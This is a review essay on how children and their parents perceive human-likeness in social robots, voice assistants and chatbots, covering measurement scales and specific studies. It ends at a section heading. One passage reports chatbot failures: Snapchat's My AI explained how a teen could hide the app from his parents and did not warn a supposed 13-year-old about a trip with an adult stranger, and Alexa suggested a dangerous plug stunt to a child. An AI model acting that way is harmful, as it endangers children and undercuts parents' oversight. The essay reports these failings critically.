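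Asking children the same questions about a person provides a baseline. Manzi and colleagues took the high scores for the person as evidence that the children could do the task. But people can do everything on the list, so a child who said yes to every question would also score the person perfectly. Adding some questions whose right answer is no would identify such children. The much lower average for the robots suggests that few of these children were just agreeing. Kim and colleagues' results for Fluffo are harder to interpret. Their five- and six-year-olds gave it 4.4 for knowing, 4.0 for perceiving, 3.7 for imagining and 3.6 for feeling, and gave their parents between 4.6 and 5. The children may have been impressed by Fluffo, or they may have just liked saying yes.

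A low score can also mislead, because saying that a robot is never angry lowers the score in the same way as saying that it has no feelings. Five-year-olds gave Nao a lower score for feelings than older children did, which seems to contradict their general readiness to see minds in robots. Manzi and colleagues looked at the separate questions and found that the five-year-olds were reluctant to say that Nao could feel negative emotions such as anger, sadness or fear. The children seem to have thought of it as a good playmate.

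Adults also seem to treat unpleasant states separately. Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, tested a 23-item version on two samples of Italian adults. They found three groups of items rather than five domains: negative states, positive or neutral states, and senses. Children's answers may not divide in the same way, but this is a reason to report negative feelings on their own.

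Scores from different studies may not be comparable even when the questions are the same. In *Shall I Trust You?*, the interviewer followed every yes with "How much? A little bit or very much?" and gave one point for "a little bit" and two for "very much". A child who thinks that a robot can do everything a little would get 25 out of 50 in that study, but 25 out of 25 in Manzi's.

A child may think Fluffo has feelings because of something about Fluffo, or because the child tends to see feelings in everything. *Kids See Human Too* (Severson and Lemm, 2016) measures that general tendency with a questionnaire adapted from one for adults. The child version has 12 questions about technology, nature and animals, such as "Does a TV have feelings, like happy and sad?" and "Does the wind do things on purpose?" According to the HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* (2025), the child answers with a thumb-up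 or thumb-down card, and after a yes chooses one of three bars to show how much. The developers chose this two-step format because younger children understood it better in pilot tests. Reviewers rate the scale 100% for how carefully it was built and tested, far above Godspeed, but that doesn't guarantee that a six-year-old can understand "Does the ocean know what it is?"

### Scales for older children

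Children can use graded answers from about age seven. Van Straten and colleagues tested three short scales on 87 Dutch children who had each spent about eight minutes with Nao. Five items measured closeness ("Nao is a friend"), four measured trust and four measured perceived support ("If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao"). Alphas were 0.84, 0.86 and 0.71. A factor analysis supported treating the three as separate concepts, though they were closely related (closeness and trust correlated at 0.73).

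The children's trust in Nao averaged 4.60 out of 5. They gave their ratings just after a guessing game in which Nao made statements such as "I love to eat fries" and they had to say whether each was true. The trust items concern honesty and good intentions, so a high score does not show that a child would believe Nao's answer to a sum. The review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* concludes that how children's trust in robots compares with their trust in adults also depends on how researchers measure trust.

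In *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?*, Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) gave families a Cozmo robot to keep and questioned 342 children aged 8 and 9 up to six times. The children rated four statements derived from Severson and Lemm's questions, such as "Cozmo can be happy and angry" and "Cozmo can think for itself". Their average rating was 2.88 out of 5 after a 26-second video and 3.42 after half an hour of play. It was 3.43 two weeks later, then fell to 3.22 over the following six weeks.

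Alpha also changed. It was 0.57 after the first play session and 0.56 two weeks later, both below the usual minimum, and then rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. With four items, that is a rise in the average correlation between them from about 0.25 to about 0.4. Kühne and colleagues suggest that the children were still making up their minds about what Cozmo was. If so, most studies of children and robots, including the monster game, question children when their answers are least consistent, because they ask only once, straight after a first meeting.

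For 11- to 15-year-olds, it may be enough to reword the Godspeed questionnaire. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) did this in *I am here for you*, an experiment on chatbot style. They changed "natural" to "realistic", "unconscious/conscious" to "not aware/aware" and "awful" to "terrible". They also replaced "moving rigidly/moving elegantly" with "communicates poorly/communicates clearly", although clear communication is not particularly human, and a well-written instruction leaflet would also score well on this item. The alphas were above 0.9 for both human-likeness and likeability. They measured trust with a single pair, "I cannot trust/I can trust", so adolescents had to decide for themselves what trusting a chatbot means.

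Few tested scales exist for children. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Vagnetti, Camp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 questionnaires on attitudes to social and domestic robots and found few made for children. The review excluded questionnaires mainly about anthropomorphism. None of the developers had calculated the measurement error, which is how much a score can vary when the person's opinion has not changed.

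### Belief, pretence or politeness

If a six-year-old says that Fluffo can see, the answer counts as anthropomorphism in the interview, whether the child is mistaken about the technology or describing a character. The system could not see, because it received only the child's speech. But the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a red panda who lived in the nearby mountains, and a red panda can see. The child might be answering correctly about the character, just as an adult would say that Sherlock Holmes plays the violin.

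A game can add to this ambiguity. To answer the monsters, a child has to go along with the idea that monsters hold opinions, which is an odd way to ask seriously whether a machine has a mind. But a serious interview might encourage the child to be polite. It would help to ask children afterwards to explain their answers, as Druga and colleagues did with five children. Gary and Larry cited Cozmo's eyes and movements, so they had at least looked for evidence.

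Politeness is difficult to detect because a child who likes an agent and a child who is being polite may both rate it highly. In van Straten's study, children who described themselves as more agreeable also reported more trust in the Nao robot (a correlation of 0.47) and more closeness to it (0.39). The researchers had predicted this, since agreeable adults tend to trust other people more, and they counted it as evidence that the scales worked. But the same correlations could appear if some children gave generous answers to every question, including those about themselves. The children answered in a different room from the robot, but an adult asked the questions, so they may still have felt some pressure to be polite.

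Researchers can study what children think of an agent without relying on words, by watching what children do. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, children placed a picture of the robot Tega in relation to a frog and a human adult, a task that needs no adjectives. They could also give Tega a sticker and choose a goodbye present for it. These measures have their own problems, since a child can give a sticker to a doll without thinking the doll wants one.

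Van Straten and colleagues report that studies using both questionnaires and observation often get inconsistent results. Kim and colleagues similarly found that children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not take more turns in conversation with it. It seems best to treat a child's rating as evidence of how the child is willing to talk about the agent, and to look for further evidence before calling it a belief.

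### Why a child's score minus a parent's score means little

Subtracting a parent's score for a chatbot from a child's makes sense only if both used the same ruler. Suppose that a score depends on how human-like the agent seems to the rater, $h$, and on the questionnaire:

$$S = a + b\,h$$

Here $a$ stands for the marks that the wording attracts whatever the rater thinks, and $b$ for how strongly it turns an impression into marks. The difference between child and parent is then

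$$S_c - S_p = (a_c - a_p) + (b_c h_c - b_p h_p)$$

The child's and the parent's impressions can be identical and the difference still won't be zero if $a$ or $b$ differs between the questionnaires.

For example, a parent might fill in the original Godspeed scale while a 12-year-old fills in Kim, Xie and Yang's version. Both give 3 for natural or realistic, 2 for humanlike, 3 for lifelike and 2 for conscious or aware. The parent circles 3 for the movement item because it doesn't apply, and the child circles 5 for the item that replaces it because the chatbot communicates clearly. The parent's average is 2.6 and the child's is 3.0, although they gave the same answers to the four items that the scales share.

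Using the same words for children and adults is better. Kim, Xie and Yang gave parents and adolescents the same items but analysed only the adolescents' ratings. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* (David et al., 2025) uses simple statements written for any age, such as "I feel that this object can be scared or calm", which people answer with no, maybe or yes. When shown a picture of a crocheted cactus with human-like features, children aged 5 to 12 averaged 6.58 out of 12 and adults averaged 1.52.

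A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how the two groups talk about a toy cactus. Its exact size is less certain, because the adults answered online, while an experimenter read the statements aloud to the children in front of their parents. The same statement can also work differently at different ages. In an earlier draft, "I feel that it is easy to talk to this object" fitted well with the other statements among adults (a factor loading of 0.68) but hardly at all among children (0.15), so David and colleagues removed it. The six remaining statements form a single scale in each group, but a child and an adult with the same impression might still choose different answers.

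It is sounder to have the child and the parent rate the same two agents and check whether they put the same one higher. In the formula above, the ranking doesn't depend on $a$, or on $b$ as long as $b$ is positive, so it doesn't matter if the two questionnaires differ. But a child who gives both agents the top mark has not ranked them, and many children may do that when average scores are as high as the 4.60 for trust in Nao.

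## Three views of human-like AI for children

A child and a parent may agree that one chatbot is more human-like than another but disagree about which is better for the child. Researchers also disagree about whether human-likeness is good for children. Some want agents for children to be warm and responsive, because children then talk and learn more. Others think this warmth gives children a false idea of what the agent can do for them. A third group thinks human-likeness alone causes neither effect, because a child can treat an agent as a companion while knowing it is a machine.

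### Human-likeness as a help

Children learn more from a television programme when an adult watches with them, asks questions and responds to their answers, but parents can't always be there. Ying Xu of Harvard and Mark Warschauer of the University of California, Irvine, therefore want the characters on the screen to have some of these conversations with children. Warschauer told UCI News that their aim was to "amplify the educational value of watching TV by making it more interactive".

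Xu, He and colleagues tested the idea in a trial reported in *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*. With PBS KIDS, an American public broadcaster, they made three versions of each of two 11-minute episodes of a science cartoon, *Elinor Wonders Why*. In one episode Elinor tries to build a fast cardboard car, and in the other she finds out why snakes shed their skin. The first version was the original broadcast. In the second, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode, waited ten seconds after each and gave a generic reply whatever the child had said. In the third, responsive version, she asked the same questions, but her reply depended on the child's answer.

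The responsive Elinor used speech recognition to turn the child's words into text, and a second program sorted the text into categories that the team had drawn up in advance. It did not use a language model that generates its own replies. When Elinor asked how she had made her car go faster, for example, the categories included its shape, colour and engine. A child who mentioned the shape heard an explanation of streamlining. A child who was wrong or unsure got an easier question, with a choice of answers or a clue, such as a reminder that one of Elinor's friends had felt tight in a shirt from when they were younger. If the child said nothing, Elinor offered encouragement ("I'm really curious about what you think"). The program's sorting agreed closely with that of a researcher who classified the same answers independently (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

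The team randomly assigned 246 children, aged about four to seven, to the three versions. All were bilingual in English and Spanish and attended the same school. After each episode, the children answered new questions, some about what they had seen and some that applied the ideas to other situations.

| Version | Children | Average score out of 45 | Elinor's questions answered at the first attempt |
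|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 86 | 25.06 | none asked |
| Generic replies | 79 | 26.87 | 69% |
| Responsive replies | 81 | 28.41 | 78% |

After allowing for age, language and earlier science knowledge, Xu and colleagues found that the responsive group scored 0.32 standard deviations above the broadcast group and 0.16 above the group with generic replies. The generic group scored 0.17 above the broadcast group, so about half of the benefit came from hearing questions at all. The added benefit of responsive replies is less certain. If responsiveness made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance 4.6% of the time in the main analysis, which left out four children with very low scores, and 6% of the time with them included, just above the usual 5% limit.

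The effect on talking was clearer. The two groups were about equally willing to answer the first question, but the odds that a child would answer then rose by about 5% with each question in the responsive group and fell slightly in the generic group. Some children in the generic group repeated themselves during the ten-second wait, apparently because they thought Elinor hadn't heard. Children who answered more questions also learned more, and this link was much stronger with responsive replies (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.19 with generic ones). Talking may have helped them learn, or children who already understood the episode may have had more to say.

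This is good evidence that a character should respond to what a child says, but weaker evidence for making the character human-like, because Elinor was the same character in all three versions and the team did not ask the children how they saw her. Xu and colleagues suggest that her responsiveness may have made children feel more connected to her and so try harder, but the corrections and clues could explain the result without any such feeling. Earlier studies make this second explanation more likely. A hidden researcher controlled the replies of Dora, another cartoon character, while four- to six-year-olds solved simple addition problems. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, the children answered just as quickly when a responsive voice replaced Dora. Children who were more familiar with Dora did answer faster, so the character may still have mattered.

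Festerling and Siraj (2021) collect several more direct arguments for human-like design in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, including that microphones that look like ears show people at once how to use a machine, and that human-like technology helps autistic children practise social skills. Children may also find it easier to raise hard subjects with a chatbot. Jayathilake and Ma found three studies in which young people confided in chatbots about secrets, family conflicts or even suicidal thoughts, because they could talk without the risk of being judged. In one, a chatbot called ChaCha asked 8- to 12-year-olds about events in their lives and how they had felt, and was designed to help them share this with their parents. Festerling and Siraj also cite clinical research in which adults disclosed more sensitive information to a virtual doctor than to a human one.

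But the argument from confiding depends on the agent being only partly human-like. The child has to find it human enough to talk to, yet a child who thought it could disapprove or tell a teacher would have less reason to confide in it.

### Human-likeness as a false promise

Nomisha Kurian of the University of Cambridge sees danger in the same confidences. She argues in a study, described in the university's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*, that chatbots have an "empathy gap". A language model learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to go together, so it can produce a sympathetic sentence without understanding the reader's situation. This usually works when the situation resembles many in that text, but can fail when it doesn't. The sympathetic tone encourages the child to think the chatbot understands, and to say more.

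Kurian cites tests in which adults posed as teenagers to talk to My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat launched in 2023. One tester said that his parents wanted to delete his Snapchat app. The chatbot encouraged him to talk honestly with them, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. Another tester, posing as a 13-year-old, described a planned trip with a 31-year-old stranger, and the chatbot did not warn her. It was friendly throughout, and Kurian thinks remarks like "That must be really stressful for you" encourage users to disclose more. She also cites a 2021 incident in which a ten-year-old asked Alexa for a challenge and it suggested a dangerous stunt with a live plug that it had found on the web. The girl's mother intervened.

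These cases are convincing evidence of the agents' failings but weaker evidence about the effect of human-likeness. The stunt would have been just as dangerous in a list of search results, and the Snapchat testers were adults who knew what they were talking to. Kurian's claim that human-likeness makes such failures worse rests on other research. In one experiment she cites, children disclosed more about their mental health to a small humanoid robot than to an adult interviewer, and the researchers concluded that the children felt less at risk of getting into trouble. This supports the claim that children confide in machines, although confiding may have helped these children. Kurian also says that AI can be "an incredible ally for children" if designers keep children's needs in mind.

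Children might also obey an agent because it seems to have authority. The evidence is mixed. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a study in which a talking doll changed children's answers to moral questions, such as whether teasing another child was all right, but could not get them to open a box they had been told to leave shut.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who has watched children with robots since long before chatbots, worries about the relationship between child and machine. She points out that a rag doll cannot reject a child, but a child may take a sociable robot's silence as dislike. As Festerling and Siraj summarise her position, conversation with a machine is a simulation that appeals to people's vulnerabilities rather than their needs, and children who make friends with voice assistants risk forgetting what it means to be human. On this view, a chatbot with perfect safety filters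 would still be a poor friend. Some parents feel the same way. Kucirkova and Hiniker interviewed eleven parents of preschool children in Norway for *Parents' ontological beliefs regarding the use of conversational agents at home*. The parents resisted the values they saw in such agents, and their ideas of what it means to be human shaped their attitudes.

Peter, Riemer and West (2025) make a different argument in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, which is about users in general. They point to research in which language models, without any real empathy, match or beat people at writing persuasively and empathetically and at inferring a person's traits from their writing. In an article for the University of Sydney, they call the systems themselves "anthropomorphic agents", although anthropomorphism is normally something that people do. If the problem lies in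 how skilfully the machine communicates, and not only in children's naive ideas about machines, then children may not grow out of it, and adults are exposed to it as well, including the parents who are supposed to supervise.

Peter and colleagues concede that the same skills can do good, for example by talking people out of conspiracy theories or persuading them to donate to charity. This means that whether human-like persuasion is dangerous or useful depends on who sets its purpose. An agent could therefore be charming without doing harm, or do harm while being honest about being a machine. They ask designers whether to "lean into the human-like abilities" or to "dehumanize" the systems, and they want rules for design, use and policy together. Bownds (2025) quotes the passage containing this question in *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*.

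*Tool or Companion?* (2026), a paper on emotional reliance, makes a similar argument about companionship. The user shares personal things and the system responds, but it has nothing at stake and nobody can hold it to account. The paper also acknowledges evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness and improve mood in the short term. So most people who think human-likeness misleads accept that it can also be pleasant and sometimes helpful, but they doubt that a child can tell when it stops being so.

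### Human-likeness as something children can handle, sometimes

Festerling and Siraj doubt that children are as confused as this suggests. In *Alexa, what are you?* (2020), they studied 27 children aged 6 to 10 through focus groups and a game modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. *Children's Perceptions of Voice Assistants* explains that they used the game to learn how children distinguish humans from assistants, not to see whether the assistants would pass. The children thought assistants could give quick, accurate facts because they were programmed and connected to the internet. They saw common sense, creativity and a better grasp of conversation as human strengths.

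In other work that Festerling and Siraj cite, children preferred to ask a person why humans sleep or why people help each other, even when they thought a machine could answer questions about electronics. Children also wanted a voice assistant to make them laugh, but were disturbed by the idea of it laughing. If children choose an assistant for its competence at particular tasks, making it more human-like might add little or even put them off.

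Festerling and Siraj also object to the common description of children as treating Alexa "as if" it were a person. They borrow the philosopher Johanna Seibt's argument that a social act is either done or not done, since someone who only pretends to make a promise has not made one. By this argument, a child who converses with Alexa is really engaging with it socially, whether or not the child believes it is human. Perhaps children who grow up with such machines are forming a new category, neither person nor object, and adults call this anthropomorphism only because they lack that category.

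Festerling and Siraj therefore think Turkle is wrong to rank every conversation with a person above every conversation with a machine. People sometimes choose a machine because it isn't human, like the patients who told a virtual doctor more. This is a fair reply to Turkle but a weaker one to Kurian, because a child may have a sensible new category for Alexa and still be wrong about whether it will notice an emergency or keep a secret. Such mistakes matter by Festerling and Siraj's own standard, since they draw on the pragmatist philosopher William James, who judged ideas by their practical consequences. They accept that the close attachments of vulnerable children raise ethical questions. They were writing in 2021, when assistants such as Alexa were much less fluent than today's chatbots.

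Other research on voice assistants supports the idea that children mix social and mechanical ways of thinking. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 93% said a familiar assistant was smart and 65% said it could be a friend, yet 83% thought it was all right to sell it. At least 48% must therefore have thought both that it could be a friend and that it was all right to sell it.

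For language models, the fullest collection of evidence is Jayathilake and Ma's systematic review. They searched three databases for studies published between 2022 and August 2025 in which people under 18 used a chatbot based on a language model, read 178 articles in full and kept 35. They then coded what the researchers had reported about features that encouraged anthropomorphism and about how children responded. Three of the four features, or "drivers", fit the factors in the theory of Epley and his co-authors: a human-like persona, with a name, voice or backstory (19 studies), supportive companionship (16) and help that adapts to the child (14). The fourth is a non-human character, such as a talking tree or an emu, whose speech, movements and images fit together (10). There were five kinds of outcome:

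| Outcome | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | 20 | Treating the chatbot as a friend, parent, teacher or teammate |
| Human explanations for breakdowns | 12 | Saying that a silent chatbot is tired, scared or dead |
| Contradictory moral treatment | 12 | Saying "please" and "thank you"; deliberate abuse by some teenagers |
| Exploring social boundaries | 10 | Telling it secrets; testing whether it remembers |
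| Dual consciousness | 8 | Saying that humans programmed it, then asking whether it feels happy |

Jayathilake and Ma use "dual consciousness" to mean holding two ideas at once, that the chatbot is a program and that it is a social being. They consider it a willing suspension of disbelief and the outcome that best protects children. Only eight of the 35 studies reported it. Researchers in the other studies may not have looked for it, so the count doesn't show that it is rare or that most children think this way.

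Thirteen of the studies used only qualitative methods, 19 combined interviews or observation with quantitative data, and three used only quantitative methods. Most involved one session or a few. Jayathilake and Ma did not exclude weak studies or estimate the size of any effect, so their counts show how many studies reported a finding, not how many children it applied to or what caused it.

Their conclusions about age need particular caution. They report that romantic attachment to chatbots and deliberate abuse of them occur only in adolescence, but both findings come from one study that included only 13- to 17-year-olds. They also say that dual consciousness is largely absent in children under about seven, but only a fifth of the studies included children that young. And they classify some children of that age as seeing a chatbot as made by humans but able to think for itself, which sounds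 like dual consciousness.

Jayathilake and Ma also conclude from the talking trees and emus that conversation matters more than appearance, so giving a chatbot a robot's face won't do much to stop children anthropomorphising it. The ten studies suggest that a human appearance isn't necessary for anthropomorphism. They don't show how much it would add, because that would require comparing human-looking and non-human-looking agents with the same conversation. Some of the non-human characters also had cartoon faces and voices, which are human-like cues.

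A more hopeful idea in the review comes from Hong and colleagues, who propose that people come to understand AI in stages, much as Piaget thought children come to understand the physical world. At first they treat the AI as a social companion, then they learn what it is useful for, and finally they grasp how it works. They move to the next stage when the AI makes a mistake or breaks down and they have to revise their ideas. If so, a six-year-old who thinks a chatbot gets tired is not necessarily in trouble, any more than one who thinks the wind is alive.

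However, breakdowns might have the opposite effect. According to the three-factor theory, people anthropomorphise more when they can't predict what something will do. Five of the 12 studies in the breakdown group fit that prediction better, at least for the first few minutes, because children in them blamed breakdowns on the chatbot being, for example, tired, scared or stupid. In the group's other studies, some children rephrased their words more simply, as they might for a friend, and some gave up on the chatbot. Most of the studies were too short to show whether the children who didn't give up later concluded that it was a faulty machine.

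### Where the views really differ

These views overlap. Kurian, like Peter and colleagues, accepts that human-like AI can do good, and Festerling and Siraj accept that it can do harm. Xu and colleagues think it may be premature to use generative AI widely in children's media. The remaining disagreement is mostly about matters of fact.

The Elinor trial could have tested whether human-likeness helps, or only responsiveness, by adding a version in which a plain machine voice asked the same questions and gave the same clues. If children learned and talked as much with that voice, the educational case for human-likeness would be weak, and designers could keep the benefit while avoiding much of the risk that worries Kurian. The same comparison would show whether human-likeness makes children rate an agent as cleverer, nicer or safer, or trust it more even when it is no more accurate.

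Jayathilake and Ma assume that knowing an agent is a machine protects children, but Kurian argues that people may confide in a chatbot even when they know it is artificial. To test whether this knowledge protects children, researchers would need to compare children who have it with children of the same age who don't, and see which group tells the agent more or is more likely to follow its bad advice. If the groups don't differ, lessons about AI and reminders that the agent isn't human may correct children's beliefs without making them safer.

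Turkle expects children to form relationships with AI that displace human ones, while Hong and colleagues expect personification to be a stage that children leave behind. The toy robot that Kühne and colleagues gave to families seemed a little less human-like to children after two months than after two weeks. But the toy makes garbled noises that soon become repetitive, whereas a chatbot can keep a conversation going. The study therefore needs repeating with chatbots, over months, and with a record of whether children who confide in them then tell their parents more or less.

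## Do children and parents see the same agent?

Researchers usually question either children or parents, so few studies directly compare how the two see the same agent. Such a comparison can show whether children agree with their own parents, and also whether children in general rate an agent higher than parents do. The answers can differ. For instance, if every child rated a smart speaker as more human-like than their parent did by the same small amount, the children's average rating would be higher, but ranking the families by the children's ratings or by the parents' would give the same order.

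### The maze study

*How smart are the smart toys?* (Druga, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 children aged 4 to 10 with their parents. Some of the children were siblings, so the 30 pairs included only 23 parents. Each person watched six videos of a search for cheese in a maze, three with a mouse and three with Cozmo, the toy robot from the monster game. In one video of each kind the searcher explored systematically, in another it went straight to the cheese, and in the third it wandered at random. Viewers rated each performance from 1 (not very smart) to 5 (very smart) and then chose whether the mouse or the robot was smarter. They also steered Cozmo through a Lego maze, guided only by the view from its camera. Children and parents did all this separately.

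In 21 of the 30 pairs, the child and the parent chose the same agent as smarter, and ten pairs gave their reasons in very similar words. Children aged 8 to 10 gave ratings closer to their parents' than younger children did, and closer than the ratings of people from different families were to each other. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. Druga and colleagues concluded that by age eight, parents heavily influence children's views of an agent's intelligence.

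The evidence shows some similarity between children's and parents' choices, but not that either influenced the other. Of the 30 pairs, 21 made the same choice, but many would have agreed by chance because most people in both groups chose the robot. The significance test for the parents is consistent with a 17 to 6 split, or 74% for the robot. If the children split the same way, a child and an unrelated parent would make the same choice about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), or in 18 or 19 of 30 pairs.

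The ratings are better evidence, because Druga and colleagues compared them with those of people from different families. But that comparison group mixed children and adults of all ages. Older children may rate robots more like adults do, and so resemble any parent as much as their own. Comparing each older child with the other children's parents would test this, but with about ten older children the result would be unreliable.

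The reasons people gave also make influence less likely. Druga and colleagues sorted the explanations of how the robot solved the maze into six kinds:

| Explanation of the robot's performance | Children 4–7 | Children 8–10 | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its senses ("sensors", seeing the cheese) | 58% | 45% | 52% |
| Its strategy | 26% | 91% | 30% |
| Its speed or success | 32% | 36% | 9% |
| Its mental abilities, such as remembering | 37% | 0% | 35% |
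| What kind of thing it is, or who controls it | 16% | 27% | 39% |
| Its feelings or wants | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The older children's ratings were the closest to their parents', but they explained the robot quite differently. Nearly all of the older children mentioned strategy and none mentioned mental abilities, while fewer than a third of the parents mentioned strategy. If the children had learned their view of robots from their parents, they would probably have picked up some of their parents' reasons too. The two groups explained the mouse more similarly, with 64% of the older children and 70% of the parents mentioning strategy. The percentages for the older children fit a group of 11, although the description of the participants gives ten.

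Even a clear match between children and their own parents could have causes other than the parents' influence. They live with the same gadgets and may have watched the same films about robots, and a parent can pick up an idea from a child. To test for parental influence, researchers could randomly assign some parents to describe a robot to their children as clever and others to describe it as following instructions, then compare what the children think of it.

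Families also disagreed about what human programming or control implied about the robot's intelligence. All the parents who mentioned what controlled the robot believed that someone had programmed it. Some children agreed, but others thought that somebody was steering it or that robots are naturally good at mazes. A nine-year-old and their mother both thought the robot less smart because humans had programmed or controlled it. An eight-year-old thought that programming helped the robot through the maze, and the child's mother rated the robot smarter because the human in control might be smarter than a mouse. Telling a child that a robot is "only programmed" may therefore lower or raise the child's opinion of it.

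Only a few of the youngest children mentioned feelings. Liam, aged four, said the mouse was fast because it was hungry, then said the same about the robot. Cozmo cannot hold a conversation, so the study provides little evidence on whether parents and children agree on how human-like a talking agent is.

### The Alexa workshops

Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, surveyed children and parents about Alexa before, during and after two three-hour online workshops. The families came from eight countries, including Indonesia, Iran and the United States. On the first day, they used a block-based programming tool to make Alexa answer questions about carbon footprints. On the second, they discussed how technology affects society. In all, 49 people took part. Twenty-seven children aged 11 to 17 and 19 parents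 answered the first survey, 40 people answered the second, after the programming, and 35 answered the last.

The children and parents answered the same questions, and the children were old enough that the words probably meant much the same to both groups. This makes their averages easier to compare than those of six-year-olds and adults. The scales do not all run in the same direction, and on the warmth scale a lower score means that Alexa seems warmer.

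| Rating of Alexa | A high score means | Survey | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | more human-like | before | 2.74 | 2.11 |
| Human-likeness | more human-like | after programming | 2.79 | 2.13 |
| Warmth | colder | before | 2.70 | 3.37 |
| Warmth | colder | after programming | 2.96 | 3.56 |
| Warmth | colder | at the end | 2.62 | 3.50 |
| Dependability | more dependable | after programming | 3.82 | 3.14 |
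| Correctness | more often right | after programming | 4.04 | 3.63 |

The children found Alexa warmer and more human-like than the parents did, but both groups rated its human-likeness below the middle of the scale. The difference in warmth is the most convincing because it appeared in all three surveys. The difference in dependability appeared in only one, and judging by the statistics, that comparison included only 18 people.

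Language may explain part of the gap between children and parents. People who used voice assistants in their first language found Alexa more human-like than people who used them in another language, perhaps because Alexa understood them better. Van Brummelen and colleagues did not control for this when they compared the generations. If more of the parents than the children were speaking a second language, Alexa may have understood the parents less well. They also compared only group averages, so their results cannot show whether the children who found Alexa warmest had parents who felt the same.

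Both generations trusted Google, Alexa and newspapers more than parents and friends to give correct information. For the adults, "parents" presumably meant their own. This finding covers only trust in facts, and it is reasonable to think that Alexa can name more capital cities than a friend can.

In their written answers after the workshops, 67% of the children and 54% of the parents indicated that the programming had changed their view of agents. Over the two days, participants came to see agents as more like friends and less like co-workers (from 3.58 to 3.24, where a lower score is closer to "friend"). The children trusted agents' information more after the discussions about society than just before them (from 2.60 to 2.35, where a lower score means more trust, unlike the correctness scale in the table). Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the children had spent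 more time with agents. The study had no comparison group of families who simply used Alexa for six hours, so it is unclear whether the lessons or the time spent with agents caused these changes.

The families also described their ideal agent on a shared online whiteboard. Of the children's phrases about how human it should be, 52% described something artificial, compared with 30% of the parents'. One participant wanted an agent "like a robot", because a human-like one "would be a bit creepy". So although these children saw Alexa as more human-like than their parents did, they were less keen for an ideal agent to be human-like. Because the percentages are based on phrases rather than people, a few participants who wrote a lot could have shifted them.

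### How children's views change with age

The youngest children in the workshops were 11, an age at which many children already think of machines much as adults do. Studies of younger children suggest that the gap between them and their parents would be wider.

Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and the humanoid robot Nao. The children watched a video of each machine at work, about 20 seconds long, then answered questions such as whether it had feelings, could think or got hungry, and whether it was all right to hit it or yell at it. Answers scored from 0 (no) to 3 (yes, a lot), except on the hitting and yelling questions, where a high score meant the act was very wrong.

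A factor analysis grouped most of the questions into three sets. *Experience* covered sensations and emotions, such as pain, hunger and fear. *Mind* covered thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad. *Moral treatment* covered whether it was wrong to hit the machine or yell at it. On mind, Alexa averaged 1.06, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above Roomba's 0.66. On experience, Nao scored highest (0.83, against 0.35 for Roomba), and Alexa did not differ reliably from Roomba. The children apparently thought that Alexa, a cylindrical speaker, could think about as well as Nao, a talking robot with a body, but was less likely to feel pain. Tamar Kushnir makes the comparison in the title of Duke University's article on the study, *'Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend'*.

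The mind score fell by an average of 0.16 for each extra year of age, or about 1.1 points on a three-point range between the youngest and oldest children. For Alexa, this means a drop from about 1.6 at age four to 0.5 at eleven. Scores for experience fell faster. Younger children were also more likely to think that a machine could choose not to do what someone had programmed it to do. Across all ages, 58% of the answers about Alexa were that it could.

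Teresa Flanagan suggests in the Duke article that older children have had more experience with the devices and so know their limits better. The study itself gives this little support, because its measure of children's exposure to technology had no significant effect. But that measure counted how many of four kinds of device a child had come across, not how much the child had used them, so it might have missed a real effect. Children may also grow more sceptical for reasons unrelated to Alexa, as they do about whether the wind is alive.

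The children agreed more on how to treat the machines. They thought it was wrong to hit or yell at any of them, with average scores between 1.84 and 1.95, though older children felt this less strongly. Children could object out of respect for property or out of sympathy, so their answers don't necessarily show that they thought the machines could suffer. One ten-year-old told the researchers that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said that "the robot will actually feel really sad".

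Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, let children answer "maybe", and many did. They gave a questionnaire to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools and interviewed 28 children aged 6 to 11 in small groups. Of the children who answered the questionnaire, 92% had a smart speaker at home.

| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
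|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Andries and Robertson conclude that most of the children overestimated the speakers' intelligence. The 35% who thought Alexa was always correct were wrong. But calling Alexa smart isn't necessarily a mistake, because the children in the interviews often used "smart" to mean having quick access to facts, which Alexa does have. They tended to rank it as smarter than children but less smart than scientists. The researchers also used the term "smart speaker" to make their questions easier to read, which may have led some children to call the speakers smart.

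Only 1% of the children classed technology like Alexa as human, and 82% chose "artificial intelligence", so few were confused about what it was. They were unsure whether an artificial intelligence has feelings. Some thought Alexa sang "Happy Birthday" because it was happy, or went quiet after a child shouted because it was sulking. Others were polite to it just in case there was "someone inside" who could be offended. An older boy credited Alexa's cleverness to "the Alexa designers and coders". Andries and Robertson did not question any parents, and they suggest adding parents' views in future research.

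### What parents see

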